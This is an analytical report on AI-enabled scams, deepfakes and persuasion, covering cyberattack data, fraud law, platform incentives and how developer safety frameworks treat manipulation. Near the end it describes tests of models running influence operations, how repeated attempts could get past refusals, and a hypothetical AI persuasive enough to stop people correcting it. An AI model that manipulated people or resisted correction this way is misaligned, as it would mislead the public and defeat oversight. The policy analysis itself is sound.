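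Provenance labels are meant to do something similar for pictures and video. A camera or an AI tool attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and a platform can show that record to viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying such a record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them.

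Even if every platform kept the labels, a forger could use software that doesn't attach them. Patchy labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more believable. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Labels are more promising as proof that a recording is genuine, since a news agency has good reason to keep its own labels intact.

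People are poor at spotting fakes by eye or ear. Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers in 2024 and found an average accuracy of about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Training and other aids raised it to about 65%. If 10 in every 1,000 videos are fake, and a trained viewer judges real and fake videos alike with 65% accuracy, the viewer will catch six or seven of the fakes but also reject about 350 genuine videos. Calling a relative back on a known number will still work as fakes improve, because it doesn't depend on spotting the fake.

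The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested", and software for detecting AI-made content as still at an early stage. Good evidence shows that filters limit bulk email and that banks stop many thefts, but nobody has yet measured how much harm most of the newer defences prevent.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks give the best recent evidence on how fast society adapts, because many unconnected people suddenly gained cheap AI tools for the same kind of crime. Defenders seemed to be ahead over the summer of 2026, when software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates. No comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

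Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's own security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, these tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and learned immediately from failure. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might not last.

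In Japan, companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026. It received 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That brought the total since April to 2,094, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous financial year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that the regulator received 303 reports in September, and that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

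Reports rose from about 10 a day in September to about 52 a day in early October. To offset this fivefold rise, defenders would have had to stop about 80% of all attacks within weeks, rather than 21% over a year. Nothing in the history of spam or bank fraud suggests that ordinary organisations can improve that quickly.

The number of reports probably overstates the number of separate attacks. One break-in at a cloud provider can expose many of its customers, and each of them has to file a report. Some companies may also have found old breaches after the news prompted them to look. Investigators think AI was used in many of the attacks, but the regulator hasn't counted how many. Most of the breaches were fairly small, and the reports don't include financial losses.

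In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The weaknesses were familiar and fixable, but many organisations had left them alone because attackers rarely found them. A forgotten password might once have gone unnoticed for years, but attackers can now find it in minutes.

The surge may partly come from attackers working through a backlog of old weaknesses. Once victims have fixed these, attackers using the same tools will find less to exploit, and attacks could fall back. This should happen if the optimistic reply is right, and a year of Japanese data would test it. If reports stay at 50 a day after companies have had time to make the obvious repairs, adaptation will have failed to keep up.

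Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gave a reason to expect defenders to progress slowly even when their AI is as good as the attackers'. An attacker's software can easily tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. Defensive software has no clear sign of success, and it works on systems that people are using. A faulty repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack, so a human has to approve each risky step. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI helps defenders find flaws, as the record number of fixes shows, but installing those fixes in thousands of hospitals and town halls takes much longer than finding the flaws.

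Defenders have some time between when a new capability appears and when it becomes widely available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. A software company can fix many problems in that time, but a school with one part-time technician may not hear about them.

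### Who is left behind, and what adaptation costs

A fall in average risk can hide a rise in risk for some people. Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of losing money to a scam, and 80 of them adopt a perfect defence. If scammers don't change their behaviour, expected losses fall by 80%. If they instead redirect all their effort to the remaining 20 people, each of those people has a 5% chance of losing money, and expected losses stay the same.

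Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk because they lack the means to defend themselves. Scams already harm poor households the most. Countries also differ in how much harm they can absorb, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the same AI capability as acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another.

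People who do adapt spend time protecting themselves. If every American adult spent one extra minute a day checking whether calls and messages were genuine, that would add up to about 1.6 billion hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $32 billion, almost half of Gallup's estimate of what scams cost Americans in 2025. Crime figures would not include any of it, and they would improve if the checking worked.

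Adaptation can also make a society less open. A company that hides its employees' addresses from scammers also hides them from customers and journalists. People who stop answering unknown numbers will avoid some scams, but they will also miss some calls from the hospital. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could require proof that each new user is human, which would make large networks of fake personas harder to build. Depending on how the platforms did this, it could also deter dissidents and whistle-blowers who can only speak safely under a false name.

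## Can existing law and platform rules contain these harms?

Many of these defences depend on whether the law makes someone pay for them. Critics of the catastrophe argument point out that much of this law already exists. Taking money by deception is fraud whether the criminal uses a letter, a telephone or a chatbot, and tricking people out of voting was a crime long before voice cloning. On this view, new laws against AI misuse would add little, and it matters more how well governments enforce existing laws, especially on payment and messaging services.

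Governments have a practical reason to concentrate on the companies whose services scammers use. Thousands of scammers may use the same few dozen banks, phone networks and social media platforms, which have offices, licences and assets. If a government can't find a scammer, it can still fine the bank that gave the scammer an account.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of Democrats answered the phone and heard what sounded like President Biden telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a street magician made the recording for $150, and a calling company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. Kramer made the calls appear to come from a number linked to a former chair of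 the state's Democratic Party. He told investigators that people were more likely to answer a New Hampshire number.

Investigators found Kramer within weeks. An industry group that tracks illegal calls traced these to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put them on the network. Lingo named its customer, which led investigators to Kramer.

Punishing Kramer was harder. State prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of voter suppression, a felony, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He admitted orchestrating the fake Biden robocalls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary, whose date the national party had not approved, was a meaningless straw poll. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025 (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

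The FCC, which regulates American phone calls, fined Kramer $6 million under a 2009 law against displaying a false number to cause harm. A human impressionist who used the same number would have broken the same law, which supports the view that old laws can apply to new tools. But Kramer refused to pay. He also ignored a lawsuit by the League of Women Voters, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and never to do anything similar again. He said he wouldn't pay that either, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

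The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that, under a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026, nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until then the fine earns no interest, and the FCC can't use it against the person in other cases. The department has five years to sue, so it has until September 2029 in Kramer's case. It has sued before, seeking a $9.9 million penalty from a Montana man over 4,959 calls, according to the Department of Justice.

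Lingo, by contrast, settled within seven months. The FCC first sought $2 million from the company and accepted $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. A phone company needs to stay on good terms with its regulator, so the case gives other phone companies a good reason to check their customers. A consultant can ignore the FCC for years, and anyone thinking of copying Kramer would see an acquittal and an unpaid fine, though also two years of legal trouble.

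### Britain makes banks refund victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Before then, a receiving bank had little financial reason to check whether a new account was collecting stolen money, because the loss fell on someone else.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study that the payments regulator commissioned, found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. Some of the unrefunded money fell outside the rules, for example because victims had sent it to a cryptocurrency exchange.

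The rules applied to all banks at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that the firms with the most money at stake improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%. Firms often improve after an unusually bad year whatever the rules, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. Many of the firms also told Frontier that the rules had led them to spend more on prevention.

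Frontier found no sign that refunds had made customers careless. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the scheme in January 2025, so most people had no reason to change their behaviour.

Some scammers seem to have switched to payments the scheme doesn't cover. Losses on personal payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing before the scheme began.

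This makes it hard to say whether the scheme was worth its cost. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, so a £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier also expects a further £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. But if the scheme caused the whole £39 million rise in foreign payments, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain, even with that further fall included. Frontier still considers a net benefit likely, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the scheme.

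The banks' own figures in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) show that losses to authorised payment scams, in which customers send the money themselves, rose by 19% in 2025 to £576 million. This seems to contradict the evaluation, but UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the case, whereas Frontier counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the scheme did. Investment scams account for about two-thirds of the increase. Without them, losses were £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025.

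UK Finance (2026) replied that counting by the date of payment gives an incomplete picture, because some victims discover the deception late. Frontier allowed for this by comparing only scams that victims reported within six months, but that method would miss a shift towards slower scams. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the scheme began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). Late claims or a new rise in fraud could explain the record.

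Impersonation scams have declined, even though voice cloning should have made them easier. Losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank fell from £137 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and the number of cases fell by four-fifths. Banks also recorded only 197 cases of criminals posing as a company's chief executive, the fewest on record. UK Finance thinks public warnings, including messages customers see while making a payment, probably explain the decline in fake police and bank calls. Making impersonation easier therefore need not make it succeed more often, at least where customers know what to expect from their bank.

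### Australia and Singapore

Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, banks, phone companies and digital platforms must work to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A company that fails to do so could face penalties of up to A$50 million per violation, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

Parliament passed the framework in February 2025, but most of its duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the financial regulator. The framework therefore can't explain much of the recent change in Australian losses. Reported losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, before Parliament passed it, and rose by 7.8% in 2025, according to the ACCC, the consumer regulator.

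| | Britain, authorised payment scams | Australia, all reported scams | Singapore, all reported scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £485 million | A$3.1 billion | S$661 million |
| 2023 | £460 million | A$2.7 billion | S$652 million |
| 2024 | £484 million | A$2.0 billion | S$1.1 billion |
| 2025 | £576 million | A$2.2 billion | S$913 million |
| Main duties begin | October 2024 | March 2027 | December 2024 |

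Other measures may have contributed to the earlier fall. Australia opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023 to share information between companies and the police. The centre now refers thousands of suspicious websites, phone numbers and advertisements to the companies that can remove them. Phone companies blocked 41.1 million scam texts in the last three months of 2025, according to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026). Reports of scams that arrived by text fell by more than 60% that year, but losses to scams that began online rose by 21%, so some scammers may have switched from texts to online scams.

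*Wrong direction*, a statement from the Australian advocacy group Consumer Action, cited the rise in 2025 as proof that the government had waited too long. In the first quarter of 2026, however, losses reported to the government's Scamwatch service were 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. Companies may have begun preparing for the new duties, but one quarter is too short to tell.

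Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, is much narrower. It covers phishing, in which a criminal impersonates a real organisation to get someone's login details and then empties the account. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending an alert for each payment, the bank bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam texts, the phone company bears it. If both met their duties, the customer bears it. In Britain, a victim can get a refund even if the bank did nothing wrong.

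Singapore's reported scam losses fell by almost a fifth in 2025, but the framework explains little of the drop. It doesn't cover payments that victims made themselves, so it leaves out most investment and romance scams. A single cryptocurrency theft had also added about S$125 million to the 2024 total, which is equal to more than half of the drop. Losses may also have fallen because, in July 2025, the police gained the power to restrict the bank accounts of people who refuse to believe they are dealing with a scammer.

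### What platforms earn from scam advertisements

British banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In 2025, 66% of authorised payment scams started online, but these were mostly small and made up 32% of losses. Platforms owe the victims nothing under the refund scheme. UK Finance (2026) calls for technology and phone companies to contribute money and for online marketplaces to verify their sellers. The banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but they are right that a platform can earn money from a fraud that costs a bank thousands of pounds.

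Reuters reported in November 2025 on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In late 2024 the company had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. An advertiser with an estimated 90% chance of committing fraud could therefore keep buying advertisements, and Meta would earn more from each one.

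According to the documents, Meta also expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. A company that cared only about money would therefore keep the advertisements and pay the fines. Meta said that the 10% estimate was rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate advertisements, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half over 18 months.

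Platforms respond when the law changes these incentives. Reuters later reported that scam advertisements in Taiwan fell sharply after the government required platforms to verify advertisers, but that some of the advertisements moved to other countries. A rule in one small market can therefore protect people there without reducing the worldwide number of scam advertisements nearly as much.

Platforms have also relaxed some voluntary rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes that users write and rate. A note appears only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful, which may take too long in the first hours after an attack or a disaster. Meta also stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations, but kept scanning for fraud. YouTube told its moderators to leave up more rule-breaking videos that they considered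 to be in the public interest. These changes probably affect political falsehoods more than scams. Meta says its changes also reduced the number of wrongly deleted posts.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer than most laws to regulating aggregate harm. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public debate and public health. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for instance by changing how they recommend posts or sell advertising, or by labelling deepfakes. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

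Under these articles, the Commission doesn't have to identify whoever made a fake or prove that any single post did much damage. If 10,000 small fakes together threaten an election, the platform has to consider their combined effect. This partly answers the objection that ordinary law deals with only one offence at a time.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened an investigation into Meta's handling of deceptive advertising and disinformation in April 2024, and another into TikTok's role in the Romanian election that December. Neither had led to a fine by the end of 2025. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. These faults can make scams and propaganda harder to study, but the Commission could prove them without showing that X had failed to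 control a systemic risk.

Proving such a failure is much harder, because the Act sets no acceptable number of scams or fakes. A platform can say it removed millions, and the Commission must then show that a reasonable company would have done more. Enforcement also has political consequences. Soon after the fine against X, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act.

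A simpler approach is to make platforms pay for particular frauds. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules under which a platform that ignores a warning about fraudulent content would have to repay the bank that refunded the victim. The bank would need to show only that the platform had received the warning and left the content up.

### Labels and election deepfakes

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. It also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that any deepfake they publish is artificial, with a lighter duty for satire and art. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. A provisional deal between EU lawmakers in May 2026 gave companies until 2 December to add the marks for AI systems already on the market.

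These duties will mostly reveal the origin of content from people who follow the law. A scammer in another country won't disclose a cloned voice, and the disclosure rule doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The marking duty reaches further because it applies to the company that makes the tool, so even a careless forger's picture may carry a mark. But the mark helps viewers only if platforms read it and display a notice, which most failed to do in the 2025 tests.

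More than two dozen American states have passed laws specifically on election deepfakes. Many require only a notice. California went further in 2024 and banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the months before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the constitutional right to free speech.

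The judge objected that the law restricted too much legitimate speech. It allowed parody with a label, but Kohls argued that a label of the required size would have filled his whole screen. The law also let almost anyone who saw a video sue its maker, so a politician's supporters could have used it to harass critics. Another federal judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii in January 2026, after a challenge by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Mendez also rejected a second California law, which required platforms to remove or label such content, because Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

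These rulings leave room for narrower laws. A state can more easily ban lies about when and how to vote than lies about a candidate's character, because lies about voting are easy to check and add nothing to political debate. Kramer's call was close to a lie about voting, since it suggested that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. Most of the 2026 advertisements that made opponents appear to say things they hadn't said were lies about character.

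### Where the rules run out

Kramer was easy to find because he lived in the United States, used his own email account and hired a company that kept records. Organised scammers in South-East Asia use false names, and the local police may be taking bribes from them. Governments can sometimes act against them by seizing their assets. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin, almost as much as Americans reported losing to fraud in 2025. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. But the case took years and depended on criminals having gathered an enormous sum in one place, so this approach offers little help against thousands of small operators.

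Most scams are too small to prosecute one by one. British banks recorded 175,809 purchase scams in 2025, in which people paid for goods that never arrived, with an average loss of £671. If each case took a detective two days, investigating them all would occupy about 1,600 detectives for a year. Police can pursue a seller who cheated 500 people, but only if someone notices that the 500 complaints are about the same seller. The Australian government has proposed automatically refunding verified losses below A$3,000, partly because investigating each complaint costs so much. This would repay victims quickly but would not help police catch the thieves.

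Much misleading content is legal. No democratic government could have banned the accurate *Chicago Tribune* story that did so much to discourage vaccination. A network of fake accounts that shares only true but one-sided stories may break a platform's rules against coordinated deception, but each story would be legal. Letting officials forbid misleading opinions would also be dangerous, because a government could use that power against its opponents.

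Responsibility for the combined harm is also divided. Australia's scam framework assigns banks, phone companies and platforms to three different regulators, while election officials and the police deal with other misuses. The Digital Services Act requires each large platform to assess the risks from its own service, but a campaign spread across ten services might look minor on each. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for AI models concerns what each developer's own models might do.

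It makes sense to divide some of the work among regulators, because bank supervisors know little about elections. If each office controls its own part of the problem, the total harm will stay small without anyone in charge of it. This works less well if the harms make one another worse, as Kasirzadeh argues, because an office that sees only fraud can't tell whether fraud is also weakening confidence in the courts. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre offers a modest model for measuring combined harm. It combines reports from five organisations, removes duplicates and publishes a single national figure each year, but it counts only scams.

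## Should AI developers treat these misuses as a catastrophic risk?

A developer may see a scam or a propaganda campaign before any bank or platform does, because the people running it ask the developer's model to write the messages. The developer can forbid such uses in its usage policy and ban the accounts it catches. It can also add the risk to its safety framework, so that a worrying test result could delay a model's release. OpenAI has tried both approaches to limit the misuse of its models for persuasion.

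### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI graded each model by the kind of human persuasion it could match at almost no cost. The model's grade after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with it.

| Level | What the model's persuasion could match | What OpenAI could do |
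|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Neither release it nor develop it further |

Even when OpenAI tracked persuasion, it didn't treat easier fraud as a reason to hold a model back. It expected a model rated medium for persuasion to be a significant aid to "typical scams or spear phishers" (spear phishers write messages to trick a particular person), but it could still release such a model.

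Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached the medium risk level for persuasion by April 2025. That month, the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

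OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. It thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as standards for labelling AI-made content. It also said that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for a tracked risk, but didn't say which criteria it failed.

### Five tests for a tracked risk

A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Fraud and propaganda fit some of these criteria better than others.

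OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a path from the AI capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fraud could cause that much damage if enough individual losses added up. The path for propaganda is longer, since an operation would have to swing a close election and the winner would then have to start a war or mishandle an epidemic. Each step could happen, so both risks meet the test, but the test excludes little because it requires only a possible path.

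Measurability is harder, because OpenAI needs a test of the model whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, and could measure how long a model keeps a scammer's target talking. But the total harm also depends on how many people an operation reaches, whether banks stop the payments, and whether an opponent uses the same tools. Two models with the same scores could do very different amounts of damage if one had a thousand users and the other a billion.

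Whether fraud is severe enough depends on the period over which losses are counted, which OpenAI doesn't specify. If AI-related cybercrime costs the world $21 billion a year, a generous estimate, the total would take more than nine years to reach $200 billion. If the annual cost grew by a quarter each year, the total would reach that amount in the sixth year. Propaganda could also be severe enough if it changed who won an election and the winner caused enough deaths, although it would be very hard to establish how many of those deaths were due to AI.

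The harm is net new only if people using the tools of 2021 couldn't have caused it at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. At 14 minutes each, the 250,000 conversations that might have reversed the 2020 result in Georgia would take human canvassers about 58,000 hours and cost about $1.2 million at $20 an hour. Canvassers were about half as persuasive as AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, so a campaign might need twice as many conversations. A presidential campaign could still afford that but a lone propagandist couldn't, so the harm is net new only for some attackers.

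Fraud has a similar problem. Scam compounds in South-East Asia already steal billions of dollars using forced labour. AI may let one person do the work of a room of captives, which is new, but that person doesn't cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage alone. Only the combined damage from many scammers could be severe, and it was already large without AI.

The last test requires that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Losses that add up slowly fail the first part almost by definition. They usually fail the second part too, because banks can refund customers and voters can replace a government at the next election. A slow harm could qualify only if there were no feasible way to repair it, which is hard to show before most of the damage has happened.

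Harms that build towards a sudden break can meet the test more easily. Albania's pyramid schemes grew for years but collapsed within months, and voters may have no way to remove a president who abolishes elections. The collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would also be immediate when it came. Measurability is a bigger obstacle for these risks, because nobody knows how to find the breaking point in advance.

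OpenAI does count accumulated harm in other areas. Its threshold for high cyber capability covers models that could greatly increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks", many of which do limited damage. OpenAI also studies whether a model could survive on its own and commit crimes that "collectively" cause severe harm. A single cyberattack can shut down a hospital within minutes, which is one reason to treat cyberattacks differently from scams. But this doesn't justify ignoring the combined damage from scams, which also builds up over many incidents.

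Tracking a risk can lead a developer to warn the public about it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, OpenAI no longer has any reason to issue a similar warning about a model's power to persuade.

### Manipulation in European law

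Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in 2026, when the company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws. The framework sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. This is close to what it was already doing under its usage policy. The framework's numerical threshold, which follows Californian law, applies to single incidents, so it leaves out unconnected scams.

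The European requirement comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed while Meta refused. Goldman and Kahn reported that, during the drafting, some members of the European Parliament complained that a new version made tests for disinformation optional. The final code requires every signatory to assess the risks of harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

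The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what people believe or do. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters were particularly concerned about long conversations in which people can't tell they're being influenced.

Under the code, a systemic risk must arise specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the European market or on society, and be able to spread widely. The code also lists features that make a risk more serious, including speed, a tendency to set off other harms, and damage that is hard to reverse, but a risk doesn't need all of them. A slow, repairable harm can therefore count as systemic in Europe even though it would fail OpenAI's last test.

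Signatories must also use a structured process to look for risks beyond the required four. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, compares this process with the developers' own frameworks. Fraud could qualify through this process, but it would have trouble meeting the first condition because a cheap older model can already write a convincing scam message. A model that could run an entire fraud by itself, from finding victims to laundering the money, would be more likely to meet that condition.

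### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, though the company calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, making it reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale". Additional harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

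This wording could cover accumulated harm because it refers to expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of one disaster that kills 100,000 people gives an expected 1,000 deaths. So do a million separate misuses that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone. However, the threshold does not quantify "severe scale", and it concerns what a model does in interactions. It fits a chatbot that persuades someone to hand over their savings better than software that generates fake photographs.

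Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, Google DeepMind must produce a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It also has to protect the model's files from theft, because thieves could strip out the safeguards. For manipulation, it recommends security strong enough to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. It considers costlier measures unnecessary because such harm has a "lower velocity" and "social defenses" can work against large-scale misuse.

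Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security for manipulative models as for models that reach its thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks. Its argument from speed also has some merit, since slow harm leaves time to respond if people notice it. But the company doesn't specify in its framework which social defences it has in mind or how well they have to work.

### Two Anthropic policies

Anthropic divides the subject between two documents. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research, but not for persuasion or fraud. Anthropic has revised this policy often, most recently in May 2026, according to the version history it published that summer.

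Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control but not manipulation, which it had added by July 2026. Legal pressure therefore seems to have done more than voluntary policy to bring the risk into developers' frameworks, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

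The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists four catastrophic risks in the law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June 2026: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of security flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development. The list does not include manipulation or fraud.

Anthropic has nevertheless published detailed tests of political misuse. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time to 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. In simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, the same models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. A real operator could try again after a refusal. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of success, an operator who made 20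 attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, although repeated attempts also make the operator easier to detect.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. The models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Two models completed more than half the tasks without safeguards, but the company thought they would still need substantial human direction.

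By September 2026, a version of the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored in the range associated with the second tier of harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show how dangerous the model was, and because the simulated people it tried to influence may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

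| Document | Harmful manipulation | Fraud as a separate category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Removed in 2025 | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Listed, without tiers | No |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Exploratory threshold | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Listed, with tiers | No |
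| EU Code of Practice | Mandatory to assess | No |

Fraud has no separate category in any of these documents, though it can partly fit other categories. A campaign that deceived millions of savers might meet the EU's definition of manipulation, and a scam that begins with a stolen password involves a cyberattack. Otherwise fraud falls under usage policies. Anthropic, for instance, tests how its models respond to people trying to commit fraud, but treats this as a question of policy compliance.

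### Would strong persuasion stay reversible?

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI judged persuasion by its present effects. He accepts part of the reasoning behind the last test, because a harm is less urgent to prevent if people can deal with it after it starts. But he thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could stop people from dealing with it, because anyone who tried to correct the damage would talk to the AI and be convinced there was none.

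Mowshowitz believes this could begin well below the critical level of the 2023 framework. He also argues that a developer should measure a dangerous capability long before it causes trouble, and that OpenAI gave this up by leaving persuasion out of both the tracked risks and the subjects of further study under the framework.

Current AI persuasion is much weaker than that, since most of its effect fades within months and covert arguments barely change opinions. To prevent any correction, an AI would have to persuade judges, journalists and political opponents as well as voters, including those who chose not to talk to it.

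His argument is also more about one extremely persuasive system than about many small misuses. A thousand scammers with ordinary chatbots wouldn't stop the police from recognising fraud. The argument is a good reason to keep testing, since a test costs little compared with training a model, and a developer that has stopped testing could miss a sudden improvement. But the argument doesn't show that ordinary scams and fakes belong in a framework for catastrophes.

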